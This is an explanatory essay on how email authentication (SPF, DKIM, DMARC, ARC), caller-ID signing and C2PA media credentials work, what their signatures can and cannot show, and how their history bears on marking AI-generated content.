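# What caller-ID and email authentication teach about marking AI-generated content

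## What a signature on a message, a call or a picture can show

Email and the telephone network both began without any check on who was sending. Anyone could write any address in the From line of a message, and a caller with the right equipment could put any number on the recipient's display. Using an address or number without the right to it is called spoofing. Engineers later added checks to both networks, most of them built on digital signatures. Email got them during the 2000s, and US telephone companies had a legal deadline of June 2021 to add them. Camera makers, software companies and AI developers have since begun to mark pictures, sound and video in similar ways, and rules requiring such marks on AI-generated content took effect in the European Union and California in August 2026.

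A phishing email forged to look like it came from a bank can show the bank's real domain (the part of the address after the @) in the From line, warn about a locked account, and link to a page that collects passwords. In *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard for one of the email checks, Herr and Levine (2026) write that spoofed business addresses are frequently used to get recipients to hand over usernames, passwords and account details.

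Phone callers who forge their caller ID often choose a number that looks local. CBS News reported on a US complaint against the telemarketer Abramovich, whose companies allegedly made about 96 million computer-dialled calls in three months, matching the first six digits of each recipient's number so that the call seemed to come from a neighbour. The forged number may well belong to someone else. In *Statement of Chairman Ajit Pai*, Pai, then head of the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote that a home-improvement seller in Arizona made 48,349 calls showing a number that belonged to an uninvolved consumer. That person got more than five calls a day from angry strangers.

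A forger could make a photorealistic picture of a burning parliament with an AI tool and post it as news. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), works through a scenario in which the forger also strips out the marks the AI tool left and takes a screen capture. He then signs the result with a certificate stolen from a device and adds a statement that a camera took it.

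### Signing and checking

A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer's software reduces the message to a short number, its hash, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The recipient's software computes the hash of the message that arrived, applies the public key to the signature, and compares the two results.

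A toy version of RSA, a signature method common in email, can be worked out by hand. A bank has a public key, the pair 3 and 33, and a private key, 7. Its message is "Your balance is 1,120", and for a hash it adds up the digits, which gives 4. To sign, the bank raises 4 to the power 7 (16,384), divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. It sends that 16 with the message as the signature. The customer's software raises 16 to the power 3 (4,096), divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4. This matches the sum of the digits in the message, so the signature is good. If a thief changes the balance to 9,120 on the way, the digits add up to 12 but the signature still yields 4, so the check fails. Without the private key, the thief has no ready way to make a signature that yields 12.

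This toy example has two weaknesses. First, someone could change the number to 2,110 and the signature would still pass, because the digit sum would still be 4. Real systems therefore use hash functions such as SHA2-256. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry body behind the main standard for signed media records, explains that with these functions even an insignificant alteration breaks the match. Second, anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

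This arithmetic shows only that someone holding the private key made the signature. It does not connect the key to a bank. For DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the signature scheme for email, the domain's owner makes the connection by publishing the public key in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Service Overview* (Hansen, Crocker and Hallam-Baker, 2009) contrasts this with the more usual arrangement, in which a third party vouches for the key by issuing a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. Secure websites, telephone companies and media tools all use certificates. Before issuing one for a website, the certification authority checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name. In *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2024), an order on caller-ID signing, the FCC counted 11 authorities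 approved to issue certificates to US telephone providers.

The recipient still needs a reason to believe the authority, so checking tools carry a trust list of the issuers or signers they accept. A tool won't trust a mathematically valid signature if the issuer behind it is not on its list, and two tools with different lists can disagree about the same file. Admission to a list depends on policy. C2PA (2025) admits any organisation that runs a certification authority and meets the requirements of its certificate policy, and it keeps a separate list for services that certify the time of signing.

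A certificate can also stop being true. The Arizona company displayed numbers from prepaid phones it had used, and kept displaying them after the phones were deactivated and the numbers could be reassigned. A certificate for a signing key usually becomes unreliable because the key is stolen or a device has a flaw. The issuer can then revoke the certificate, giving notice that it is no longer valid even though it has not expired. Revocation has no effect unless the checking tool looks for that notice. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be tricked into signing an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked its certificates, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* recounts. Months later, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of C2PA, found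 that one checking tool still reported such an image's signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA's specifications make checking for revocation optional because of privacy concerns.

Pictures signed before a key was stolen may still be good, which is a fair reason not to void everything the key signed when it is revoked. C2PA uses trusted time-stamps to separate these pictures from later ones, so that a revocation can apply to only some signatures. This works only if nobody can swap the time-stamp, and Golaszewski and colleagues swapped it undetected.

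### Who vouched, what changed, and what is true

The word "verified" can refer to four things: who vouched for an item, whether anyone has changed it since, whether the sender is honest, and whether the content is true. A valid signature is good evidence of the first two. It is no evidence of honesty or truth, as the designers of these schemes openly acknowledged. Hansen and colleagues write that a message which was untrustworthy when sent will be "equally untrustworthy" after a successful check. Herr and Levine write that a DMARC pass implies no judgment of the message or of the domain's owner. C2PA's explainer for media states that provenance, the recorded origin and editing history of a file, cannot by itself establish that the content is accurate.

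A signature shows who vouched for a message, call or picture, which may not be the person who wrote the message, made the call or took the picture. An email signature identifies a domain, which may belong to a company with thousands of staff or to a mailing service acting for one. A signature on a call identifies the phone company that signed it. A signature on a picture usually identifies the maker or operator of the camera or software whose key signed the file.

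A signature can reveal changes only to what the signer signed, and only if they were made after signing. A telephone signature protects the caller's number and some details of the call, but not what the caller then says. C2PA lets a signer leave parts of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone did this with location data, and Golaszewski and colleagues changed a picture's location without triggering a warning from the checking tool. If someone crops a picture in a tool that keeps no record and then signs it in one that does, the new signer has implicitly vouched for the crop.

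In the opening cases, a signature or caller-ID check can be valid even though the content is deceptive. A crook who registers a domain one letter away from the bank's (Hansen and colleagues call it a "cousin" name) can validly sign his mail, and the check will correctly show that the cousin domain signed it. A telemarketer with every right to a number can pass the caller-ID check and then sell a holiday that does not exist. Horshack's flying pug carried the signature of a real Nikon and had not been changed since signing, but it was not a photograph.

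An accurate signature can also make a real picture look fake. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a genuine news photograph and uses an AI tool to make one trivial edit. The tool signs the file and truthfully records that AI changed part of it. If a website then shows only the label "AI", viewers will dismiss a real event. Young and colleagues propose that the site show where the edit was made, with a thumbnail of the original.

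The narrow information a signature provides is mostly useful for building a reputation. A mailbox provider that wants to remember which senders behave badly needs an identifier that forgers cannot use. Otherwise it will penalize a bank for mail sent by phishers posing as the bank. Hansen and colleagues say the purpose of a signature is to supply a reliable name, so that other systems can use their own data to judge whoever is behind it. A receiver learns over time whether a sender is honest. Reporters, fact-checkers and courts still have to determine whether a message is true, and they may find the signature useful as one piece of evidence.

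A missing or broken signature is harder to interpret. It may mean that the message was forged, that the sender never signed it, or that a machine altered it in transit. Herr and Levine caution that legitimate mail sometimes fails the DMARC check. C2PA's published answer begins with "Maybe" on the question of whether people should distrust media without its credentials.

### Marking, carrying and checking

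Every scheme of this kind needs someone to mark the message, call or file, intermediaries to carry it, and someone at the far end to check the mark and act on the result by delivering, blocking, labelling or warning. The intermediaries may be mail relays, mailing lists, transit carriers between two phone companies, or social media platforms. One company can hold more than one role; a social media platform, for example, carries the pictures people post and is also the natural place to check them.

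If the sender adds no mark, the receiver has nothing to check. Intermediaries often drop the mark, which makes an honest sender's file look like an unmarked one. Some social media sites remove metadata during upload, as Young and colleagues note, and taking a screenshot also removes it. The FCC requires intermediate phone companies to pass signatures along unaltered, but caller-ID signing works only on networks that use internet technology, so a call that crosses older equipment can lose its signature there. The mark also has no effect if the receiver ignores the result of the check, which the standards allow. Under DMARC, a mail receiver may honour the domain owner's request to reject messages that fail authentication, or may do something else.

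Losses at signing, transmission and checking multiply. Suppose that 80 percent of senders sign, 80 percent of signatures arrive intact, and 80 percent of receivers check them. If the three rates are independent, coverage (the share of all traffic that arrives with a signature that can still be checked) is 64 percent, and receivers check signatures on only about 51 percent of all traffic. If any one of the rates is zero, receivers check no signatures at all.

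The schemes also differ in who wants the mark. A bank wants its mail to verify, a clinic wants patients to see a verified number, and a news photographer may want a capture credential, which is signed metadata recording that a camera took the picture. But someone passing off a generated picture as real does not want it to carry an AI-origin mark, a machine-readable signal that an AI system made or changed the content. The same technology can serve both purposes, since a C2PA manifest, the signed record that travels with a file, can identify either a camera or an AI system as the source.

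The table below covers more than signatures. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a published list of the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DMARC is a published policy that ties the SPF and DKIM results to the From address the reader sees. STIR/SHAKEN is the caller-ID signing scheme. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself that a machine can detect. Many watermarks are built to survive editing, so finding one cannot show that a file is unchanged.

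| Scheme | Who marks | What is marked | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | The domain's owner, by publishing a list of servers | Nothing in the message; the list covers the servers that may send for the domain | The receiving mail system |
| DKIM | The sending domain, or a service or intermediary that handles the mail | The message body and selected headers | The receiving mail system |
| DMARC | The domain's owner, by publishing a policy | Nothing in the message; the policy covers use of the domain in the From address | The receiving mail system, which may or may not follow the policy |
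| STIR/SHAKEN | Usually the caller's phone company | The caller's number, with a grade for how well the company knows the caller | The recipient's phone company |
| C2PA | The camera, editing software or AI tool | The file's content, apart from any excluded parts, and the record of its origin and edits | A checking tool, website or platform |
| Watermarks | Often the provider of the AI tool | The pixels, sound or text | Anyone with access to the detector, sometimes only the provider |

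## Email from 2003 to 2011, when servers and messages were first authenticated

Mail servers send messages to one another using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which dates from 1982. The sending server opens a connection and gives its name, then a return address in a command called MAIL FROM. It then transmits the message, which has a separate From line for the recipient to read. The two addresses are like the return address on an envelope and the letterhead on the page inside. SMTP doesn't require them to match, and it gives the receiving server no way to check whether the sender has a right to use either one.

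This freedom had legitimate uses. A news website could let a reader email an article to a friend under the reader's address, and a traveller could send email from a work address through a hotel's server.

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience in Davos that spam would be solved in two years. CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006* reports that Microsoft was working on ways to establish "proof" of who had sent a message. Gates also described puzzles that would take a mass-mailer's computer a lot of computing power to solve, and a fee that recipients could charge strangers. He expected the fee to win out in the long run. Spam continued past the deadline, and Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* reports that Microsoft later put it at 97 percent of all email.

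### An SPF check

*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) includes a sample message that can illustrate both schemes. Joe, at joe@football.example.com, writes to Suzie, at suzie@shopping.example.net, with the subject line "Is dinner ready?" and tells her that his team lost the game.

For SPF, the owner of football.example.com publishes a line of text in the domain name system (DNS) that lists the servers allowed to send the domain's mail. A domain with two mail servers might use this record, which Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, the specification for SPF, recommends over several clumsier ones:

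`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.1 ip4:192.0.2.129 -all`

Suppose Joe's server connects to Suzie's from the address 192.0.2.129 and gives joe@football.example.com in MAIL FROM. Suzie's server fetches the record for the domain in that return address and reads it from left to right. The first entry doesn't match the connecting server's address but the second does, so the result is a pass.

If a spammer's machine connects from 203.0.113.50 and gives the same return address, neither entry matches. The check then reaches "all", which matches everything, and the minus sign in front of it makes the result a fail. A domain owner who is less sure of the list can write "~all" instead, which gives a softfail, meaning that the server is probably not authorised. With "?all", the result is neutral. In every case, the receiving server decides what to do with the message.

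Few companies send all their mail from their own servers. A company that uses an outside newsletter service can add an "include" entry pointing to that service's SPF record, which the receiving server must make another DNS query to read. The standard allows at most ten entries that need such queries, counting those inside the included records, and an eleventh makes the whole check return an error. Without this limit, an attacker could publish a record full of references to a victim's domain, send mail to thousands of servers, and cause them all to flood the victim with queries. Companies can exceed the limit by subscribing to enough services for staff mail, marketing and customer support. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) found that 4.8 percent of domains with SPF exceeded it.

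### A DKIM signature

DKIM protects the message and ignores the server that delivers it. In the sample, Joe's mail leaves through a server belonging to the parent domain, example.com, which signs it in these steps:

1. The server hashes the body, from "Hi." to "Joe."
2. It starts a new header field containing that hash, the signing domain (example.com), a selector ("brisbane") and a list of the header fields it will protect. These are Received, From, To, Subject, Date and Message-ID.
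3. It hashes the listed fields together with the new field, leaving the space for the signature empty.
4. It signs this second hash with its private key and puts the signature in the empty space.

Suzie's server reads the domain and the selector, then looks up the public key in the DNS at brisbane._domainkey.example.com. It recomputes both hashes and checks the signature. If someone has changed "We lost the game" to "We won the game", the body no longer matches its hash. The forger can't fix this by replacing the hash, because the signature covers the field that contains it.

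A selector is a name for one key among several. Selectors let a company give its newsletter service a separate key and withdraw it later without disturbing other mail. They also make keys easy to replace. The owner publishes a new key beside the old one, starts signing with the new one, and removes the old one once mail in transit has arrived.

Mail systems sometimes alter spacing or rewrap long header lines in transit, which would keep exact hashes from matching. A signer can therefore choose a "relaxed" setting, under which both sides remove most of these differences before hashing, though a changed word still causes a mismatch.

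### What the two checks leave open

A phisher can pass both checks while showing a bank's address. He registers his own domain, publishes an SPF record for his server, uses that domain in MAIL FROM, and signs the message with his own DKIM key. He then puts the bank's address in the From line. SPF doesn't check that line, and Kitterman warns that readers who don't notice the mismatch may get a false sense of security.

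DKIM usually signs the From line, but the signing domain doesn't have to match the domain in the From address. In one legitimate example message, the signature is from example.com and the From address is at football.example.com. Crocker and colleagues let receivers decide whether to require a match, partly because they doubted how well that requirement would work against attackers.

Legitimate mail can also fail SPF when a server forwards it. Suppose Joe writes to Suzie's old college address, and the college forwards her mail to shopping.example.net. If the college's server keeps Joe's address in MAIL FROM, Suzie's server receives the message from a machine that isn't on football.example.com's list, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature still verifies because the college didn't change anything the signature covers.

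Mailing lists cause the opposite problem. Most put their own address in MAIL FROM, so SPF can pass for the list's domain, but many also add a tag to the subject or a footer to the body, and either edit breaks Joe's DKIM signature. DKIM lets a signer cover only the first part of the body so that a footer doesn't break the signature, but then anyone else can add text at the end too. The list can also add its own signature, which identifies the list and not Joe.

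| What happens to the message | SPF | DKIM |
|---|---|---|
| Joe's server delivers it directly | Passes | Passes |
| Suzie's college forwards it unchanged, keeping Joe's return address | Fails | Passes |
| A mailing list uses its own return address and adds a footer | Can pass, for the list's domain | Joe's signature fails |
| A phisher forges Joe's From line but uses his own domain for both checks | Passes | Passes |

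Because signatures can break in so many ways in transit, Crocker and colleagues advise receivers to treat a message with a broken signature like one with no signature. That protects subscribers to mailing lists, but a forger loses nothing by leaving the signature off. Suzie's server can't tell from DKIM alone whether example.com signs all its mail or only some of it. DMARC, which followed in 2012, addressed this gap and the missing link between the signature and the From line.

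### Sender ID and the end of MARID

Engineers had been proposing ways to list a domain's mail servers since the late 1990s, and SPF took shape in 2003. Its developers put the record in an ordinary DNS text entry because a new type of entry would have been harder to get approved and deployed. In 2004, SPF and a competing Microsoft proposal, Caller ID for E-mail, were merged into Sender ID. Sender ID also checked a list of servers but could take the sender's address from the message's headers, which brought the check closer to the address a reader sees.

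The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards by consensus, set up a working group called MARID to settle on one design, with a draft standard due in August 2004. Microsoft had applied for a patent on part of the method. It promised to license the technology free of charge, but wanted to stop software developers from passing the licence on to others, which open-source projects need to do. On 2 September the Apache Software Foundation, whose SpamAssassin filter was in wide use, announced in *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID* (2004) that it could not adopt the scheme under those terms. AOL, until then one of the scheme's biggest supporters, withdrew later that month, as InternetNews' *IETF Shutters E-Mail Working Group* recounts. The IETF closed MARID on 22 September.

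People involved disagreed about how much the patent mattered. Dave Anderson, who ran the mail software company Sendmail, told CBS News (*Patent Spat Kills Anti-Spam Plan*) that the group would have agreed if not for the patent. John Levine, a spam researcher who later co-wrote the DMARC standard, blamed a lack of real-world data, and Dave Crocker, later an editor of the DKIM standard, blamed the rushed schedule. The closing notice supports Levine and Crocker more than Anderson. Hardie writes in *IETF MARID Working Group to Close* (2004) that members had disagreed from the outset about what the record should contain and how to check it, and that the licensing question made these disagreements harder to resolve. CBS News noted that the patent talks reopened technical disputes that members had thought were settled.

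The IETF decided to let the designs compete. A revised Sender ID that used existing SPF records appeared within weeks, as Seltzer reported in *Sender ID Rises From the Dead, Spooky Patent and All* (2004). In April 2006 the IETF published both schemes as experiments, noting in Wong and Schlitt (2006), *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in E-Mail*, that there was no general technical consensus. Microsoft had predicted that smaller senders would have to follow once enough large companies used Sender ID, but they didn't. Mori, Takahashi and colleagues surveyed the 500 most visited websites in 2011 for *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?* and found valid SPF records on 289 and Sender ID records on only 31, all of which also had SPF.

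Signatures were easier to standardize. Yahoo had developed a scheme called DomainKeys, and engineers from Yahoo, Cisco, Sendmail and PGP Corporation wrote its successor. The IETF published it as the first DKIM standard, Allman, Callas and colleagues' *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (2007).

### Spammers publish records too

A spammer who owns a domain can publish an SPF record for it as easily as a bank can. In 2004 Scott Chasin of the email security company MX Logic said in the TechNewsWorld article *Survey Finds Spammers Embracing Sender Authentication* that anyone could buy a throwaway domain for $5 and give it an SPF record.

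The article covered a study by CipherTrust, another email security company, of about two million messages received by its customers between May and August 2004. CipherTrust's announcement, *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* (2004), reported that 34 percent more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF, and that a spam message was three times as likely to pass as to fail. A reader's comment on The Internet Patrol, a consumer website, puts the pass rates at 3.8 percent for spam and 2.8 percent for legitimate mail, so very little mail of either kind passed. Only 31 of the 1,000 largest US companies had adopted sender authentication by then, up from 11 in May.

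Stephane Bortzmeyer, an engineer at the registry for French domain names, doubted the CipherTrust study. In *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts* (2004), he pointed out that the study mentioned Sender ID records, which did not yet exist, and said he had found very few SPF records among the spam in his own mailbox. But MX Logic's counts supported CipherTrust's. In one week of late summer 2004, 16 percent of more than 400,000 spam messages came from domains with SPF records, according to iTnews' *Spammers using new email authentication protocol*. The following June, MX Logic sampled 17.7 million messages of all kinds. Nine percent came from domains with SPF records, and 84 percent of those were spam, according to LWN's *Spammers Most Likely Users Of E-Mail Authentication* (2005).

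The 84 percent figure is hard to interpret without the share of spam in the whole sample. If 84 percent of all the mail was spam, a domain with an SPF record was no more or less suspicious than one without. Mori and colleagues provide both numbers for a later period. They took a month of delivery logs from a company network, used a commercial filter's scores to separate spam from legitimate mail, and worked out the SPF result for each message. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

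| SPF result | Messages | Of which spam | Share that was spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1,273,994 | 174,380 | 14% |
| Neutral | 48,956 | 22,750 | 46% |
| Softfail | 271,253 | 108,517 | 40% |
| Fail | 110,867 | 85,152 | 77% |
| No usable record | 2,269,749 | 1,175,843 | 52% |
| All messages | 3,974,819 | 1,566,642 | 39% |

On this network, a message that passed SPF was less likely to be spam than the average message. This reflected who was using SPF at the time, and spammers could change it by registering domains and publishing SPF records for them, as many already had. Mori and colleagues found SPF records on 37 percent of about 66,000 domains on a spam blacklist. Some of these records authorised every address on the internet, so any hijacked home computer could send mail that passed. Others listed the servers of respectable webmail companies, apparently to make the domain look legitimate.

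Rejecting every message that failed was not safe either. On this network, it would have blocked 85,152 spam messages and 24,574 legitimate ones. Among softfails, legitimate messages outnumbered spam. Mori and colleagues attributed most of these failures to forwarding and to people sending from an address through another company's server.

### Short keys at large firms

In December 2011 Zachary Harris, a mathematician in Florida, got an email from a Google recruiter and suspected it was forged. *How a Google Headhunter's E-Mail Unraveled a Massive Net Security Hole* (Zetter, 2012) reports that the signature was genuine, but Google had made it with a 512-bit RSA key, half the minimum length in the DKIM standard. Harris thought the short key was a recruiting test, so he worked out the private key and sent each of Google's founders an email that appeared to come from the other. He got no reply,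 but two days later Google had switched to a 2,048-bit key.

Working out the private key meant splitting a large number into its two prime factors, which is easy for a small number like the 33 in the toy example of RSA. For a 512-bit key, this took Harris about 72 hours and $75 of rented computing. SecurityWeek reported that Yahoo, Twitter, Amazon and eBay also used 512-bit keys, while PayPal, LinkedIn, HSBC and US Bank used 768-bit keys. Harris thought a government could factor the 768-bit keys, though he didn't have the resources to do it himself.

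The companies had set up short RSA keys and then forgotten about them while computing got cheaper. RSA itself had not failed. Harris also found careless receivers that accepted signatures from keys marked as tests, although the standard requires them to treat such mail as unsigned.

The standard is partly to blame. Crocker and colleagues require signers to use at least 1,024 bits for long-lived keys, but they also require receivers to be able to check signatures made with 512-bit keys. The IETF raised the minimum for receivers in 2018, but SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack* describes a later survey in which the software developer Andreas Wulf still found 1,726 keys shorter than 1,024 bits among 476,617 DKIM records. He cracked a 512-bit key in under four days and used it to send forged mail with valid signatures. Most of the mail services he tried rejected the mail, but some accepted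 it.

### Signatures on leaked mail

The designers of DKIM wanted a signature to last until delivery. Crocker and colleagues state that archiving messages is not a design goal. But the signature stays in the message's headers, and anyone can save a copy of the public key. If a thief publishes Joe's mail ten years later with the headers intact, strangers can use a saved key to check that example.com signed those exact words. Joe's provider's server signed the message without involving him. Before DKIM, he could have said that the thief made the message up, and the message alone would not have proved him wrong.

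In *Ok Google*, a blog post from 2020, the cryptographer Matthew Green asked Google to give people that deniability back. He argued that a signature needs to be reliable only while the mail is in transit, which usually takes minutes or hours. Google could change its keys regularly and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge a signature with an old key, so a valid signature would no longer show that a leaked message was real. Signatures made with Google's old 512-bit key are already weak evidence, because anyone with $75 could have done what Harris did.

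Before publishing a private key, the owner would have to remove the matching public key from the DNS and wait for late mail to arrive, or forgers could use the private key to sign new messages. Publishing the key would also not make a leaked message deniable if someone had checked and reliably time-stamped it beforehand.

The reply to Green is that the public sometimes needs to know whether a leak is real. In 2016 WikiLeaks published email stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Some Democrats suggested that parts of it might be doctored, and outsiders used DKIM signatures to show that particular messages were intact. Signatures can also expose a forgery slipped in among real messages, which protects the victim of the theft. This argument is good when the mail belongs to people with public power, but much weaker for a private person facing blackmail,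 whose provider signs their mail the same way. Reporters can also authenticate a leak in other ways, such as asking the people who received the messages. They need some of these methods anyway, because a valid signature doesn't show whether the thief held back the next message in the thread.

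## Email from 2012 to 2026, from published policies to mailbox providers' requirements

Yahoo, Gmail, Facebook, PayPal and other large companies set up DMARC in 2012 (Virus Bulletin, *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, 2014). DMARC ties the SPF and DKIM results to the From line and lets a domain's owner tell receivers how to treat mail that fails.

### A DMARC check

A bank that owns bank.example would publish a line of text like this one in the DNS, under the name _dmarc.bank.example:

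`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example`

The "p" entry sets the policy for mail that has the bank's domain in the From line and fails the check. With "none", the bank expresses no preference about such mail. With "quarantine", it asks receivers to treat the mail as suspicious, which usually means putting it in the spam folder. With "reject", it asks them to refuse delivery. The "rua" entry gives an address for reports.

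When a message arrives at Suzie's server, the server works through these steps:

1. It takes the domain from the From line.
2. It looks up the DMARC record for that domain, and tries the parent domains if it finds none.
3. It runs the SPF and DKIM checks and notes which domain passed each one.
4. It compares those domains with the one in the From line. If at least one of them matches, the message passes DMARC.
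5. If neither matches, it looks at the policy and decides what to do.

The standard calls a match alignment. Strict alignment requires identical domains, while relaxed alignment, the default, requires only that both domains belong to the same organisation. The signature on Joe's mail is from example.com, so it matches the football.example.com in his From line under relaxed alignment but not under strict. Herr and Levine note that nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient.

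The table shows four messages, assuming that both example.com and the bank have a reject policy.

| Message | Domain that passes SPF | Domain that passes DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe writes to Suzie directly | football.example.com | example.com | Passes |
| Suzie's old college forwards Joe's message unchanged | None | example.com | Passes |
| A phisher puts the bank's address in the From line | The phisher's | The phisher's | Fails |
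| A mailing list adds a footer to Joe's message | The list's | None | Fails |

The phisher's message passes two checks but still fails DMARC, because neither check was for the bank's domain. Suzie's server can refuse it before accepting delivery, with an error such as "Email rejected per DMARC policy for bank.example". The forwarded message fails SPF but passes DMARC, because one aligned pass is enough and its signature provides one. If Joe's provider had relied on SPF alone, the forwarded message would have failed DMARC too. Herr and Levine therefore forbid domains with a reject policy from relying only on SPF.

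The reports help an owner find such problems in advance. Participating receivers send the owner regular summaries, ideally daily, of the mail they got under the domain, showing which servers sent it and whether it passed. A bank may learn that criminals are using its name, or that its own marketing department hired a newsletter service without giving it a signing key. The usual advice is to start with "none", read the reports, fix what is broken and only then ask receivers to block anything.

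For its first 14 years, DMARC was not a formal internet standard. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) announced the revised version, known as DMARCbis during its long drafting, which came out in three documents on 20 May 2026. The core document is now a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track. It changes little about the check itself. Receivers now query the DNS, instead of consulting an outside list, to work out that two companies under .co.uk are separate organisations. Domain owners can no longer apply a policy to a percentage of failing mail, but they can mark a policy as a test, which asks receivers to apply the next milder one.

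### Yahoo and the mailing lists

On 4 April 2014, Yahoo changed its DMARC policy for yahoo.com to "reject". Companies that send bulk mail had used DMARC without much trouble, but Yahoo was the first major mailbox provider to apply such a strict policy to its users' personal mail.

John Levine, later co-editor of the revised standard, ran a mailing list for his church. In *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list in the world* (2014), on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, he describes a "blizzard of bounces" after one member posted from a yahoo.com account. The list used its own return address and altered the messages, so they failed DMARC as the footer example does. Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself refused them. Mailing list software often treats repeated refusals as a sign that a subscriber's address is dead, so a Gmail user could lose her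 subscription because a Yahoo user had written to the list.

The large providers bounced mail from Levine's lists, even though the lists had never sent spam and had SPF and DKIM set up correctly. Supporters of DMARC had argued that mail systems can identify the servers that run mailing lists and would exempt them.

Criminals were sending forged mail in the name of Yahoo and its users. In a statement reproduced in Word to the Wise's *Yahoo Statement on DMARC policy* (2014), the company wrote that the new policy had "nearly stopped" them overnight, and apologised that many legitimate messages were bouncing too. Levine thought Yahoo could have rejected forged Yahoo mail at its own servers without affecting anyone else. That would have protected Yahoo's users, but not a Gmail user who received a message forged to look as if it came from a friend's yahoo.com address.

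Yahoo counted about 30,000 affected sending services. On a mailing list for network operators, Miles Fidelman, who ran his own lists, compared the change to a denial-of-service attack on his system. Laszlo (2014) replied that Yahoo had declared such messages spam, and that list operators would have to evade its filters "just like every other spammer".

Levine changed his mailing list software to replace yahoo.com addresses in the From line with "Address redacted". Other lists substituted their own address, or a reversible version of the author's, such as bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. Herr and Levine write that all mailing list software has since adopted some workaround of this kind. The mail is delivered, but the From line no longer contains the author's real address, and the DMARC pass authenticates the list's domain instead of the author's.

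AOL adopted a reject policy later the same month, after a similar wave of forgeries, according to *Global Mailbox Providers Deploying DMARC to Protect Users* (2015). Yahoo gave four weeks' notice before extending its policy to ymail.com and rocketmail.com in November 2015. *Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy* (2015) attributes part of the trouble in 2014 to the lack of warning.

The revised standard favors mailing lists. Domains whose users might post to them should not publish a reject policy, and receivers must not refuse a message solely because of that policy. Without other evidence, receivers are to treat a failing message as if the policy were quarantine. But Herr and Levine admit that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that their own advice is unlikely to change this.

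### ARC

In 2019 the IETF published a proposed repair, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC). Under ARC, a mailing list checks Joe's message when it arrives and records the result in a new header. The list then adds its footer and signs both the altered message and the record. Suzie's server finds Joe's original signature broken, but it can read the list's signed statement that the signature was good on arrival. Any later forwarder adds its own statement, forming a chain.

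A spammer can exploit ARC by posing as a mailing list. He can write a message in Joe's name, attach a statement that Joe's signature was valid, and sign the statement correctly. Suzie's server can rely on that statement only if the list is honest, and ARC provides no way to check. ARC also doesn't record what an intermediary changed, so the server can't use it to distinguish an added footer from a rewritten message.

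In their April 2026 draft, *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, Adams and Levine report that nobody built a reputation system for intermediaries that worked across the internet. Even early adopters fell back on fixed lists of trusted forwarders. Adams and Levine declare the experiment over and ask the IETF to retire ARC. ARC's useful parts would go into DKIM2, a planned successor to DKIM.

Mail servers may continue to use ARC for a while after its formal retirement. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* still required ARC headers on forwarded and mailing list messages in early 2026, and DMARCguard's *ARC Email Authentication* lists Apple's iCloud as requiring them from bulk senders. A mailing list operator in 2026 may therefore have to add headers that the draft advises receivers not to rely on.

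### How many domains use DMARC

The best public measurement is *From Matrix to Metrics*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology study by Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, presented in February 2026. Every day from April to December 2025, they looked up the DMARC records of the 100,000 most popular domains on the Tranco list, a website ranking made for researchers. They also read the settings that can undo a strict policy. Subdomains normally inherit the main domain's policy, but an owner can ask receivers to reject mail forged under example.com while setting the policy for its subdomains to "none". A phisher can then write from support.example.com, whether or not that subdomain exists.

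On the first day, the 100,000 domains divided as follows:

| What the DMARC record asks of receivers | Domains |
|---|---|
| No record found | 44,414 |
| Record with errors that make it invalid | 625 |
| Take no action, for the domain or its subdomains | 28,133 |
| Act on only some of the failing mail | 983 |
| At least quarantine all failing mail | 11,163 |
| Reject all failing mail | 14,682 |

A record existed for 55.6 percent of the domains, but only about 26 percent had one that asked receivers to act on all forged mail. By December, the share with a record had risen to 58.4 percent, and the share with the setup that Länge and colleagues recommend, full rejection plus reports, had risen from 13.1 to 14.8 percent.

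Other scans cover more domains or later dates. In the table below, "enforcement" means a policy of quarantine or reject, though the exact definition varies between scans. Some percentages are calculated from the scans' counts.

| Scan | Sample | With a record | At enforcement, of all domains | At enforcement, of those with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 56% | 26% | 47% |
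| Chenard, August 2026 | 99,300 popular domains | 58% | 37% | 64% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Top million | about 46% | about 22% | 47% |
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | Top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% | 44% |
| DMARCguard, 2026 | 5.5 million | | 12.8% | |

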